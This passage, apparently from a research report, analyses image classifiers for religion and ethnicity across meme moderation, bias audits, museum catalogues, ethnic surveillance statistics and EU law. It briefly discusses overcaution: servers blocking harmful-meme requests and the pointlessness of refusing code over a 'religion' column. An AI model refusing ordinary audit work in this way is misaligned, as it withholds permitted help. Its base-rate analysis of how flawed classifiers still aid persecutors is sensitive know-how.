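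ExPO-HM used these labels to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). The model was trained first on written definitions, much as human moderators start by studying a rulebook, and then on judging memes. After training, its F1 score for recognising attacks on religion rose from 29.2 to 67.1, and its score for attacks on race rose from 42.5 to 51.5. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses attacks or flags attacks that aren't there. People rated the trained model's explanations at 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 meant that a moderator could use the explanation only after major edits.

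*HarmTrace* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models more precisely than earlier work did. It collected 10,662 memes and asked models to decide whether each one was harmful. For the harmful ones, the model also had to name the target, quote the words that referred to it and draw a box around it in the picture. The best general-purpose model got everything right for 47.95% of the harmful memes. The models tested included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. The test is also strict, because a model that correctly spots an attack on Muslims still fails if it draws the box in the wrong place. Special training raised a small model's score from 17.58% to 52.51%.

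This test's design is as useful as its scores. The correct answer for a harmless meme leaves every field about the target empty. A filter built this way doesn't put a religious label on an ordinary picture of a Muslim family, whereas Alibaba's moderation software could flag a picture just because a Uyghur was in it. Li and colleagues also point out that recording the target and the evidence lets a reviewer check the decision, which helps a user who wants to contest it.

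Better marker detection would not fix every failure. On the Arabic memes in *AHA-Memes*, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 45.7% of the hateful ones and GPT-5 detected 28.2%. The researchers read Gemini's explanations for its misses and found that it had generally interpreted the images and dialect correctly but mistaken sectarian and religious attacks for humour or satire. A small model trained on labelled Arabic memes detected 65.6% of the hateful ones, so the larger models apparently recognised the markers well enough but lacked training on this kind of meme.

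A platform could avoid image classification altogether by reading only the text, but it would probably miss more hateful memes. In AHA-Memes, a language model that read only the words in each meme found 59.6% of the hateful ones, compared with 65.6% when the researchers combined it with an image model. The test set contained about 337 hateful memes, so the text-only version missed about 20 more, a smaller loss than the example with the geese might suggest. But the researchers had left out memes without any text, which a text-only filter would never catch.

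The platform could also rely on users to report hateful memes. This requires no classifier, but the people under attack then have to see the memes and do much of the reporting. Matching uploads against known hateful pictures spares them some of that, but doesn't catch new memes.

Platforms and governments can also use moderation tools for other purposes. If a platform stored the target of each meme next to the account that posted it, it could search for people who often post about Islam, and so could a government that demanded the data. A government could also order the platform to hide everything about a minority. The safest design labels targets only in memes that the filter has already flagged as hateful, and stores the label with the moderation case instead of the user's profile. The platform then loses some ability to study how it treats ordinary posts about each group, but it can recover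 this by testing the filter on a fixed set of pictures.

Refusals also hinder this work. ExPO-HM excludes OpenAI's reasoning models from its comparison because the memes' harmful content led the company's servers to block over 30% of requests.

### When filters remove ordinary religious pictures

A filter can also harm the people it is meant to protect. If most of the headscarves in its training data appear in hateful memes, it may learn to treat any headscarf as a sign of hate and remove harmless pictures of people wearing one, such as wedding photographs.

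*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes how two older models, LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, classified a harmless meme as hateful almost entirely because it contained the word "Jewish". One of their explanations referred to offensive stereotypes that weren't in the meme. A filter could make the same mistake with a skullcap or a Star of David.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often platforms remove ordinary religious pictures. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two researchers reviewed posts from the social network Bluesky for harm of every kind. They judged 2.7% of a random sample unsafe, compared with 83.7% of the posts that Bluesky had moderated, which means they considered about one in six of the moderated posts safe. Some of these cases are presumably honest disagreements. AHA-Memes cites a study of memes in which annotators from five countries agreed on the labels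 only 74% of the time.

The moderator from the opening example could check her filter fairly easily by collecting harmless photographs of women with and without headscarves and comparing how often it flags each group. A headscarf detector would help her gather the pictures, and she wouldn't need to know anyone's religion. She could also pick out a few hundred by hand, which might take an afternoon. Sorting by hand is less practical for rare markers, such as a particular sect's style of turban, or if she wants to repeat the check every week on new posts.

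### How a bias audit works

The moderator's check is a small bias audit. In an audit, a researcher divides test cases into groups and compares how often the software makes mistakes in each.

Suppose a bank's app checks that a customer's selfie matches the photograph on her identity card. The bank tests it on 1,000 women, all genuine customers, 100 of whom wear headscarves. The app wrongly rejects 30 women, 12 of whom wear headscarves. The overall error rate is 3%, which may look acceptable, but the rate is 12% for women in headscarves and 2% for the others (18 of 900). A woman in a headscarf is therefore six times as likely to be locked out of her account.

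The bank can't discover this unless it knows who wears a headscarf. It also needs enough of these women in the test, because an observed rate of 12 in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 20%. With only ten women in headscarves, it might have seen no errors.

Suppose the bank sorts the pictures with a headscarf detector. It detects 75 of the 100 headscarves but also wrongly reports one on 50 of the 900 women not wearing one, perhaps because of hoods or long dark hair. If these mistakes are unrelated to the app's own errors, the bank will get the results in the right-hand column.

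| | Rejected, with correct labels | Rejected, with the detector's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Women in headscarves | 12 of 100 (12%) | 10 of 125 (8%) |
| Bareheaded women | 18 of 900 (2%) | 20 of 875 (2.3%) |
| All women | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |

The bank would still notice a problem, but the gap would look much smaller than it is. The gap can also look larger than it is if both programs make errors on the same pictures. If poor lighting made the detector report headscarves that weren't there and also made the app reject the customer, the "headscarf" group would include many badly lit photographs, and its error rate would look higher than it really was.

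Marker detection is enough for this audit. The app fails because fabric covers part of the woman's face or hair, and it would fail in the same way if she were a Sikh or wore the scarf against the cold. Her religion matters if the bank wants to know whether it disadvantages Muslims overall. To find that out, it would be better to ask a sample of customers than to rely on photographs, because many Muslim women don't cover their heads.

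Some of the work doesn't require detecting or inferring anyone's religion or ethnicity. For example, if a bank has a table with one column for "headscarf" and another for "rejected", a model can write the code to compare rejection rates without seeing any faces. Refusing because a column is called "religion" or "ethnicity" wouldn't protect anyone.

### Guessed labels and self-reported ones

An audit by ethnicity is harder because a researcher can't simply see ethnicity in a picture. For FairFace, a collection of about 108,000 photographs, paid annotators assigned each face to one of seven racial groups. OpenAI used FairFace to test whether GPT-4V recognised people's race equally well across groups. A high score on such a test means the model agrees with the annotators, who may have been wrong about the person. A Uyghur, for instance, could be labelled East Asian, Middle Eastern or white,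 depending on the face and the annotator.

Guessed labels are cheap to collect and suit research on discrimination by appearance. However, they work poorly for testing whether software fails group members who don't look the way annotators expect. Those people end up in another group's figures, so the audit may miss the cases where the software goes wrong.

Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) uses the answers of the people in the pictures. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or regions, according to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*, and the participants were told about the risks before they consented. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) compared FHIBE with 27 earlier collections used in fairness tests. Most consisted of pictures scraped from the internet,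 only four mentioned consent, and seven had been withdrawn by their makers.

Participants in the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) had to give at least one world region for their ancestry, such as Africa or Asia. They could choose several and add a smaller area, such as Central Asia or Western Africa. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) explains that the collection also covers differences in cameras and in surroundings such as lighting. A researcher who finds more errors for one group can therefore check whether its pictures were darker.

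The broad regional labels let a company check whether its software makes more mistakes with people of Central Asian ancestry. Because they don't separate Uyghurs from Kazakhs or Uzbeks, the labels alone wouldn't be much help to someone building a Uyghur alarm, but a company also can't use them to check whether its software makes more mistakes with Uyghurs in particular.

Self-reported labels also cost more. Xiang and colleagues found the collection challenging and expensive to make, according to Nature Asia. It includes 1,981 people, an average of about 24 per country or region, with roughly five pictures each. That is too few to measure error rates for most countries, let alone for small minorities within them. A company that wants those figures would have to recruit more people or accept guesses.

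The company could instead ask its own customers to volunteer their ethnicity for a test. This would give it labels for the people who use its software, though volunteers may differ from other customers, and members of a persecuted group have good reason not to answer. Their absence would leave a gap in the audit, but that is better than having software infer the ethnicity they chose to withhold.

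The main risk with these collections is that someone can also use faces labelled by ethnicity to train an ethnicity classifier. FairFace is large enough for this, and its makers released a trained model along with the pictures. European law allows some labelling of lawfully obtained data, but that doesn't prevent someone from reusing the labels. An auditor can reduce the risk by keeping the labels in a separate file, publishing only the error rates and deleting the file afterwards. Other researchers then can't check the result on the same data, which matters because companies in this field often test their own products.

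An AI model helping with an audit should therefore prefer existing self-reported labels where they are good enough. If the user has none, it can suggest asking people to label themselves or detecting the specific thing that causes the errors, such as a head covering. Guessing ethnicity from faces is justified mainly when the research is about how people look to others, and then a small sample labelled by hand is often enough.

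### Symbols in museum collections

Art historians recognise many saints by the objects shown with them. Saint Peter usually holds keys, and Saint Catherine of Alexandria often stands beside a broken wheel. A museum with 50,000 photographs of paintings could use software to find keys and wheels, so a student looking for Saint Peter would also find pictures whose titles don't mention him.

Such a program identifies the religion only of painted figures, so the worst result of a mistake is a bad catalogue entry. The main difficulty is that a marker's meaning depends on where it appears. The Virgin Mary nearly always wears a veil, so a headscarf detector run on European altarpieces would mostly find Christians. A filter for Nazi symbols could flag a Buddhist statue with a swastika on its chest, because Asian religions used the symbol long before German political movements did.

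A museum may not need image software for this. Curators have often already listed the figures in a painting, and a text search of the catalogue will find them. But the search misses works that nobody has described in detail, which may be most of a large collection.

A detector trained to find saints in oil paintings is unlikely to turn into surveillance software, because it would probably do badly on street cameras and a museum has no use for live video. If a user who claims to be cataloguing altarpieces asks an AI model to make the detector work on moving crowds, the model has good reason to ask why.

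Photographs in museums are more delicate. Some show people who are still alive or have living grandchildren, and colonial officials took others to illustrate supposed racial types. Software that sorted those pictures by ethnic appearance would repeat what the officials did. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) contrasts Facebook's rules on identity terms in its automatic picture descriptions with the practice of museums, whose staff write descriptions by hand. Writing by hand is slow, but a curator can look in the archive for the sitter's name and community, or describe the clothes if there is no record.

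## How accurate the classifiers are and what their errors do

Software that identifies Muslim women by their headscarves is correct only when it has detected a real headscarf and the wearer is Muslim. A program can detect headscarves reliably and still often be wrong about who is Muslim, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which of these it measures.

In India, a head covering is weak evidence that a woman is Muslim. Roughly 80% of Indians are Hindu and 14% are Muslim. Based on Pew Research Center's figures on head covering, 1,000 typical Indian women would include about 470 Hindus and 125 Muslims who cover their heads. Software that detected head coverings perfectly and labeled every wearer Muslim would be right about one time in five. In a country where few women except Muslims cover their heads, the same software would be right most of the time, though it would still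 miss Muslim women who don't cover theirs.

People also draw the wrong conclusions from religious clothing. Balbir Singh Sodhi, who ran a petrol station in Mesa, Arizona, wore a turban because he was a Sikh. On 15 September 2001, a man who wanted revenge for the attacks four days earlier took him for an Arab or a Muslim and shot him dead. Other American Sikhs have been assaulted for the same reason. The killer's error was in what he inferred from the turban, and software that treated turbans as a sign of Islam would make the same error about every Sikh wearing one, however accurately it detected turbans.

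Vision-language models sometimes make stranger mistakes. In *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025), researchers had small models match pictured people to occupations and explain their choices. Qwen-2.5-VL-3B recognised a man's turban and chose "criminal", on the grounds that turbans are "often associated with certain criminal subcultures or gangs". Another answer described a bindi, the dot that many Indian women wear on the forehead, as a headpiece.

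Such guesses are common. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested several models, each on more than 100,000 pairs of a face and a question. A photograph of a face can't show whether someone is dangerous, ill or qualified for a job, so the correct response to questions like these was to decline. The weakest model answered 99% of the questions that its input couldn't settle.

### Tests on Chinese ethnic groups

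*Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) studied Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean students, none older than 22. More importantly, it included no Han Chinese, who make up about nine in ten people in China, and the software had to label every face Uyghur, Tibetan or Korean. The result therefore doesn't measure how often a street camera would mistake a Han passer-by for a Uyghur, the error rate a police force would most need to know.

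In an earlier experiment that did include Han faces, Wang, He and Zhao (2016) trained a program to sort people into Han, Uyghur and non-Chinese (*Facial Ethnicity Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*). It was right 99% of the time on average, according to *DeepEthnic* (2019), a later paper that lists results in the field. But the program performed poorly when lighting and head position changed, according to *Iraqi Kurd or Arab Male Authenticity Detection Based on Facial Feature* (Abdulrahman and Mustafa, 2024), and both change often as people walk down a street.

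Outsiders can't easily check the student study. Its journal issued an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers, in September 2020. A longer version, *Correction to "Expression of Concern"* (2024), explains that the authors dated the photographs to 2014, although a 2010 paper and a 2012 thesis had apparently used images from the same set. The authors gave the journal nothing further to resolve the discrepancy. The notice is not a retraction.

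Another publisher, the engineering association IEEE, did retract a different study that used the same faces. IPVM reports that IEEE said it did so because the database no longer existed and the authors had not responded about whether the students had consented. An unsigned consent form for the 2018 study, obtained by IPVM, didn't mention that the research was about identifying particular ethnic groups. Times Higher Education's *Publishers urged to take stronger stance on Uighur persecution* reported that the publisher Springer Nature added notes about consent to two papers.

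These notices concern consent and record-keeping. They are not evidence that software can't tell the groups apart in a good photograph.

### How the choice of categories changes the score

Classifiers score very high on broad categories. *A Facial Feature Discovery Framework for Race Classification Using Deep Learning* (2021) reports 100% accuracy at separating Asian from non-Asian faces in FERET, a collection of posed portraits. On a different collection, the same method scored 92% at separating Vietnamese people from everyone else.

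A classifier's accuracy score also depends on the mix of people in the test. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) used general image models to turn faces into lists of numbers, then trained simple classifiers to sort these into four broad ethnic groups. The best combination of image model and classifier was right 95.84% of the time. Three versions of SAM, the forerunner of Meta's SAM 3, scored exactly 76.00% with each of three different classifiers. Most likely, 76% of the pictures showed people from the largest group and the classifiers had learned to name that group every time, in which case a score of 76% on this test shows no ability to tell the groups apart.

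A more recent test removed that shortcut by using equal numbers of faces from seven groups. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, showed about 2,000 faces from the FairFace collection to small models that anyone can download. The best model was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. All the models did poorly on Latino and Southeast Asian faces. MMaDA-MixCoT labelled no faces from either group correctly when given only a tightly cropped picture. Another model labelled 84% of the Southeast Asian faces as East Asian.

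Today's leading models are much stronger than these and would probably score higher, though only at agreeing with FairFace's annotators.

| Study | Categories | Pictures | Best score | Score without any skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Uyghur, Tibetan, Korean | Posed students | 78% | 33% |
| Wang, He and Zhao | Han, Uyghur, non-Chinese | Several face collections | 99% | Depends on the mix |
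| Sony and colleagues | Four broad groups | One large face collection | 95.8% | Probably 76% |
| Atabuzzaman and Thomas | Seven broad groups | Balanced part of FairFace | 69.3% | 14% |

Some distinctions that would matter to a persecutor are apparently hard to see. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026), an economic study of online platforms, estimated drivers' ethnicity using their names first and their photographs second. The researchers found face software useful only for telling drivers of African origin from the rest. It didn't help separate drivers of Arab origin from the majority, so they relied on names for that. Someone trying to find people of Arab descent in Europe would probably do better with names than with photographs.

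### From the photo studio to the street

Street cameras film people from above, in the rain, half turned away, or wearing a scarf and sunglasses. Researchers can include such pictures in training, and surveillance companies presumably do. But Healy's survey of Chinese products contains no measured error rate from a working street system, only advertised functions and one sample score. The police forces that bought Uyghur alarms may know how often they give false alarms, but they haven't published the rate.

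Programs also learn things about a test that have nothing to do with faces. When Atabuzzaman and Thomas gave MMaDA-MixCoT pictures that showed more of the background, its score on East Asian faces rose by 24 percentage points, evidently because it used the background as a clue. That clue would not help on a street in Shanghai, where everyone has the same surroundings. Similarly, if researchers take their Uyghur faces from one collection and their Han faces from another, the program may learn to tell the two groups apart by the camera used.

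Small collections of pictures make these problems hard to notice. Abdulrahman and Mustafa trained software to tell Kurdish from Arab men in Iraq and report an accuracy of 96.73%. Their abstract gives 260 pictures for each group, but their methods section gives 130. They enlarged the training set to 1,093 pictures by rotating, flipping and brightening the originals, which adds variety but no new people. If the smaller number is right and they kept a third of the pictures for testing, the result is based on fewer than 90 faces. They also report a precision of 0.86 for the model, so about one in seven of its positive answers was wrong even on their own test.

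A city also contains people from groups the researchers left out, such as Kazakhs, Uzbeks and Turkish tourists. Software trained only on Han and Uyghur faces has no correct label for them. It would probably flag many of them as Uyghur, and tests on Han and Uyghur photographs could not predict how many.

### Why rare groups produce so many false alarms

Suppose 10,000 of a city's 1,000,000 inhabitants, or 1%, belong to a minority. The police have a classifier that correctly flags 90% of the minority's members and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If every inhabitant passes a camera once, the classifier flags 9,000 members and 49,500 of the other 990,000 people. Its precision, the share of flagged people who belong to the group, is 9,000 out of 58,500, or about 15%.

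In general, if *b* is the minority's share of the population (the base rate), *s* the share of members that the system catches and *f* the share of other people that it wrongly flags, then

precision = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

When *b* is small, nearly everyone who passes the camera belongs to the second group, so even a low *f* produces many false alarms. Cutting *f* from 5% to 0.5% raises precision to about 65%. The table repeats the calculation for a very small minority and for one that makes up half of the city, roughly the Uyghur share of Xinjiang's population.

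| Minority's share of the city | Members flagged | Others flagged at 5% | Precision | Others flagged at 0.5% | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 95% | 2,500 | 99% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% | 4,950 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 2% | 4,995 | 15% |

The same software is therefore most often right in places like Xinjiang, where police have least use for it.

Overall accuracy doesn't show this. In the city with a 1% minority, the first version of the system is right about 95% of the inhabitants, but a system that never flagged anyone would be right about 99%. Even with the 99% accuracy that Wang, He and Zhao achieved, half of a classifier's alarms would be false if it caught 99% of the minority and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, because it would flag 9,900 people from each group.

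The sum assumes that everyone passes once, but a commuter passes the same camera hundreds of times a year. If the errors were random, a false alarm rate of 0.5% per pass would flag nearly one in ten non-members within 20 passes. Errors are probably far from random, though, because software that misreads a face once is likely to misread it again. The false alarms would then fall repeatedly on the same people, those whose faces resemble the ones the software has learned to label as Uyghur.

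### Whether a face has a correct label

Two people can usually agree on whether a photograph shows a headscarf, but many scholars of race hold that the same isn't true of a person's race. Societies created racial categories, define them differently from place to place and keep changing them, so a man whom Americans call Black might be recorded as *pardo*, or brown, in a Brazilian census. If these scholars are right, a classifier can match the labels someone assigned, but there is no further fact about the face for it to detect, so it is misleading to call that agreement "accuracy".

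*One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) compared the racial categories that classifiers trained on different face collections gave to people from eight ethnic groups. On a scale where 1 means the classifiers always agree and 0 means they agree no more than chance would produce, the score was 0.96 for Koreans and 0.94 for Icelanders, but 0.47 for Filipinos and 0.35 for the Baloch, who live mainly in Pakistan, Iran and Afghanistan. The lower scores suggest that race is not simply visible in a face, though the samples were small, at 27 to 49 faces per group.

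A system can reproduce the categories that people use even if they have no biological basis, as the men at Rwandan roadblocks did. In China, identity cards officially record whether someone is Uyghur, and a police force would judge its classifier by how well it predicts what is on the card. The high scores for Koreans and Icelanders also show that some conventions are stable enough for quite different programs to learn.

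The low scores for the Baloch show that they don't fit neatly into broad categories such as "white" or "South Asian". A program trained on thousands of Baloch faces wouldn't have to use those categories, so the scores don't show that nobody could build a detector for the Baloch.

In *Do They All Look the Same?*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2016) trained software to tell Chinese, Japanese and Korean faces apart. It was right 75.03% of the time, while people were right 38.89% of the time, barely better than the 33.33% expected from guessing. The software had found real differences between the pictures, but the features that distinguished the groups included fringes and smiling as well as bushy eyebrows. A fringe is a matter of fashion and can be removed by a haircut, and smiling for a photograph is largely a habit.

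If people are bad at judging ethnicity from faces, the labels that annotators assign by eye are doubtful too. *Age, Gender and Fine-Grained Ethnicity Prediction Using Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a collection of East Asian faces that the researchers had only East Asian annotators label, since people tend to judge faces from their own group better. That may have made the labels more accurate, but software trained on them still learns to reproduce the annotators' guesses.

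The social view is right about what these programs measure, and it is a good reason for an app not to tell a blind user that a stranger "is" Korean. It does less to protect people from a government, because officials who already have a list of categories and the power to enforce them can act on those categories just as easily when they are conventions rather than facts.

### Whether better accuracy would help

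Critics of these systems often and rightly point to their mistakes. In the example, the first version of the system flags more than five people outside the minority for every member it flags. The harm to those people depends on what happens after they are flagged. A man who can show an identity card with his correct ethnicity may be delayed ten minutes, but someone whose file now contains a false entry may be delayed repeatedly and never learn why.

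But an inaccurate system can still be useful to a persecutor. Police who stopped people at random in that city would find one member of the minority in every 100 stops. If they stopped only people flagged by the 15% system, they would find one in every six or seven. The system also narrows the search from a million people to 58,500 while missing only a tenth of the minority. Police who can check identity cards can then rule out the false alarms themselves.

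If an engineer cuts the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5%, the classifier flags 44,550 fewer people outside the minority, but it still flags 9,000 members. Police with enough officers to follow up every alarm would find the same 9,000 members either way, so the change would help only people outside the minority.

Few police forces have that many officers. Suppose this one can follow up 10,000 alarms. With the old software, about 1,540 of the people the police reach are members, compared with about 6,450 with the new software. The police reach four times as many members, even though they have no more officers and the new software flags no more members than the old. If they detain the members they find and let everyone else go, the fall in false alarms means they detain more members.

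The system's errors also protect, for the moment, the 1,000 members it misses. Raising the share it catches from 90% to 99% would reduce that number to 100. Dutch Jews who lived on false papers were in a similar position, because they were safer the less the authorities could verify.

OpenAI also noted about its own FairFace tests that a model could recognise race equally well in every group and still cause unequal harm, depending on where people used it.

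Honest users gain nothing from a classifier's errors. Fewer errors give a blind person a better description and a bank a more reliable audit. So even a harmless-looking request to "reduce false alarms" in a headscarf detector can help or hurt the women it detects, depending on whether anyone is waiting to act on the alarms.

The argument from error also offers no protection to the people a classifier identifies correctly. A Sikh whose attacker mistakes him for a Muslim can truthfully say that he isn't one, and it may save his life, but it does nothing for the next Muslim the attacker meets. Similarly, a campaign against Uyghur alarms that relied on the Han Chinese they wrongly flag would leave out the Uyghurs' own complaint, which is that the police are looking for them at all. As the software improved, the campaign would have fewer errors to cite, even though Uyghurs would have more reason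 to object.

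## What European law prohibits and allows

The European Union bans some classifiers of race and religion. The ban is in Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers software that infers a person's race, religion or certain other traits from their body. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a system that "claims to be capable" of deducing religion from tattoos or faces, so the ban applies even if the system doesn't work.

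The Guidelines of the Commission, the EU's executive, are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. For now, the Guidelines are the best indication of how regulators will read the article, which is much narrower than Access Now and its partners wanted.

### The conditions of the ban

The ban applies only when five conditions hold at once. The first is that somebody places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. Placing it on the market means supplying it commercially in the EU for the first time, even free of charge or as an online service. Putting it into service includes building a system in-house and then running it. Because both definitions refer to the EU, a German company that sold a religion detector only to a foreign police force would apparently not break this ban, though export controls on surveillance technology might stop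 the sale.

The system's purpose must be biometric categorisation, which means assigning people to categories based on their biometric data. The definition excludes features that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. The European Commission gives the example of a filter that analyses a shopper's face to show how a product would look on them. A social network that guessed its members' politics from their photographs to send them political messages wouldn't qualify for this exclusion, because advertising doesn't technically require the guess.

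The AI Act defines biometric data as personal data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, fingerprints or way of walking. Unlike EU data protection law, it doesn't require that the data can identify the person. An ethnicity classifier would therefore use biometric data even if it couldn't tell individuals apart.

The ban also applies only if the software categorises people individually. The Future of Privacy Forum treats "attribute estimation", which estimates traits such as age or ethnicity from bodily features, as analysis of a group and therefore outside the ban. But the European Commission lists it as individual categorisation, even when the purpose is to count people. The Commission's reading makes more sense, because a program that reports how many people of each race crossed a square normally has to classify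 each of them first.

Finally, the system must be intended to infer a trait on a closed list: race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. The table shows how the Commission applies these conditions in the Guidelines and in a later draft on "high-risk" systems, which the Act allows if they meet extra requirements.

| What the system does | The Commission's view |
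|---|---|
| Infers religion from faces or tattoos | Banned |
| Infers race from voices | Banned |
| Sorts people by skin or eye colour | Not banned |
| Sorts airport passengers by ethnic origin | High-risk |
| Follows a person with a red scarf | Not based on biometric data |
| Moderates pictures by their content | Not based on biometric data |

Skin colour is an obvious way around the ban, since a police force could search its footage for people with dark skin without mentioning race. The Future of Privacy Forum asks how the ban will apply to systems that don't explicitly infer a sensitive trait but produce similar results.

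The same distinction suits apps for blind people, because most of the people Bennett and colleagues interviewed preferred "a person with darker skin" to a guess about race. The article has no exemption for accessibility. A blind person who uses such an app privately has no duties under the Act, but the app's provider does. An app designed to announce strangers' religion from their faces would risk being prohibited. The provider of a general description app could argue that the app has no such purpose.

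### Whether "race" includes ethnicity

The ban's list includes "race" but not ethnic origin, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects data about "racial or ethnic origin". This difference could determine whether a European company may sell a Uyghur detector.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat race and ethnic origin as separate. The Commission starts from the GDPR's list of sensitive traits, removes those that the ban already covers, and lists ethnic origin among the rest. Software that infers ethnic origin from faces would then be high-risk and subject to duties such as risk management and human oversight. In the airport example, staff could use the categories to compile passenger statistics or support "targeted operational measures". On this reading, the AI Act would regulate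 a European version of the Uyghur alarm but not ban it.

There are good arguments against this reading. EU discrimination law generally treats racial and ethnic origin together, and a vendor shouldn't be able to make a banned product legal by changing the label from "race" to "ethnicity". Vendors don't always separate the two either. Tiandy's developer kit, for example, classed Uyghurs as a race. If a buyer wanted the software because most Uyghurs are Muslim, using it might also count as inferring religion from faces. But the European Commission holds that regulators should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. Lawmakers also knew the GDPR's longer phrase and chose the shorter one, so the wording supports the Commission's narrow interpretation.

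The requirements for high-risk systems of this kind don't apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments to the AI Act, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. After that date, a vendor can generally keep selling a product without meeting the requirements if it was lawfully on the market beforehand and its design stays the same. If the Commission is right about ethnic origin, only laws other than the AI Act could currently block an ethnicity detector.

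### Headscarves and crosses

The European Commission does not count sorting people by "clothes or accessories, such as scarfs or crosses" as biometric categorisation. Its 2026 draft adds hats, gloves and watches. This is presumably because a scarf is not a characteristic of the body.

A camera that alerts a guard whenever a woman in a headscarf walks past therefore falls outside the ban, because it doesn't use biometric data. This would be true even if the security firm in the opening example advertised it as a way to find Muslims. The camera wouldn't be a high-risk biometric system either. The European Commission takes the same view of police software that tracks a fleeing suspect from camera to camera by clothing colour and body outline.

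Oddly, software that infers a Coptic Christian's religion from a cross tattooed on his wrist therefore meets the conditions of the ban, but software that infers it from a cross on a chain doesn't. Beards are part of the body, so a system that inferred from a man's beard that he is Muslim would probably count as biometric, though the Commission doesn't discuss beards. Giving more protection to marks that people can't remove makes some sense, but the reasoning is weaker when a woman considers covering her hair a religious duty.

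French state schools have forbidden pupils to wear conspicuous religious dress since 2004. Article 5(1)(g) wouldn't prevent a headteacher there from installing a camera at the gate to find girls in headscarves, the reverse of the Tehran university's search for girls without them.

The exclusion may be narrower in practice, because classifiers learn to use any feature of a picture that helps them predict the label. A program trained on photographs labelled "Muslim woman" could rely on skin and facial features as well as the scarf, and it would then be using biometric data to infer religion. To stay safely outside the ban, a vendor would need software that detects the scarf without analysing the face.

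### What data protection law catches

The GDPR generally forbids organisations from processing data that reveals someone's religious beliefs or racial or ethnic origin, whether the data comes from their face or their clothes. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, the Court of Justice held in a case involving Meta that processing counts as sensitive if it allows such information to be revealed, even if the information is incorrect. A record of an identifiable woman in a headscarf passing a corner at 8:40 is therefore probably sensitive data if a firm uses it to pick out Muslims, even if the woman is Sikh.

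The GDPR has exceptions, but few would help the security firm. One exception requires explicit consent, which the firm can't obtain from everyone on a pavement. Another covers information that people have made public themselves, and the firm might argue that a woman who wears a headscarf in public has made her religion public. The EU's data protection authorities rejected a similar argument in their 2020 guidance on video surveillance, because people don't intend to publish sensitive information just by walking past a camera.

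A separate data protection law, the Law Enforcement Directive, governs police. It allows them to process sensitive data only when strictly necessary, and it prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination based on race, ethnic origin or religion. A system that alerted police to every headscarf would be hard to defend under either rule.

Data protection law applies to whoever handles the data, so it doesn't stop a company from selling a headscarf detector or a programmer from writing one. Article 5(1)(g) also covers sellers, but only of classifiers that use biometric data. The law therefore applies to classifiers for worn markers mainly once someone runs them on real people, when outsiders may not know that the system exists.

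The two laws can also conflict. If a volunteer explicitly agrees to let software infer her religion from her face, the GDPR may allow it while the AI Act bans it. The Future of Privacy Forum wants further guidance because the AI Act states that it doesn't affect the GDPR. The European Commission considers that the ban restricts what data protection law would otherwise allow. That seems the better view, since permission under one law doesn't normally excuse a breach of another.

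Britain left the EU before the AI Act and has no equivalent of the ban in Article 5(1)(g), but it kept most of the GDPR. A British company can sell software that infers religion from faces, and a customer can use it on volunteers who explicitly consent. In the EU, the ban makes that product illegal even with consent. The law on headscarf detectors is nearly the same in both places, because neither bans their sale and both treat information about religion as sensitive.

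### Labelling pictures and the police exemption

Article 5(1)(g) exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as collections of photographs. The European Commission explains that developers may need sensitive labels to check that every group is fairly represented in their data. One of its examples is labelling that keeps a recruitment system from offering members of an ethnic group fewer interviews. The exemption protects the kind of bias audit that Sony's FHIBE collection supports. It is less certain to protect audits that use images of faces scraped from the internet, the source of most older collections, because the auditor may not have acquired the images lawfully.

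The police part of the exemption is harder to interpret. Its last words cover "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement" without repeating that the data must come from a lawfully acquired dataset. Read alone, those words would let police use a live camera to sort passers-by by race. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, supports a narrower reading because it refers to police sorting legally acquired data by characteristics such as hair or eye colour. The Commission's examples concern material suspected of showing child abuse, where police could filter pictures by a victim's age or by distinctive marks on an abuser's hands.

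The recital doesn't settle the question, because sorting by hair colour was never banned and the exemption would be pointless if it permitted nothing more. The recruitment example shows that the exemption can cover labels for ethnic groups, and the text doesn't forbid police to apply such labels to footage they already hold. A force with a month of lawfully recorded video could plausibly argue that it may filter the video by race, but live sorting would be much harder to justify. Either way, the force would still have to comply with the Law Enforcement Directive.

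### Research and national security

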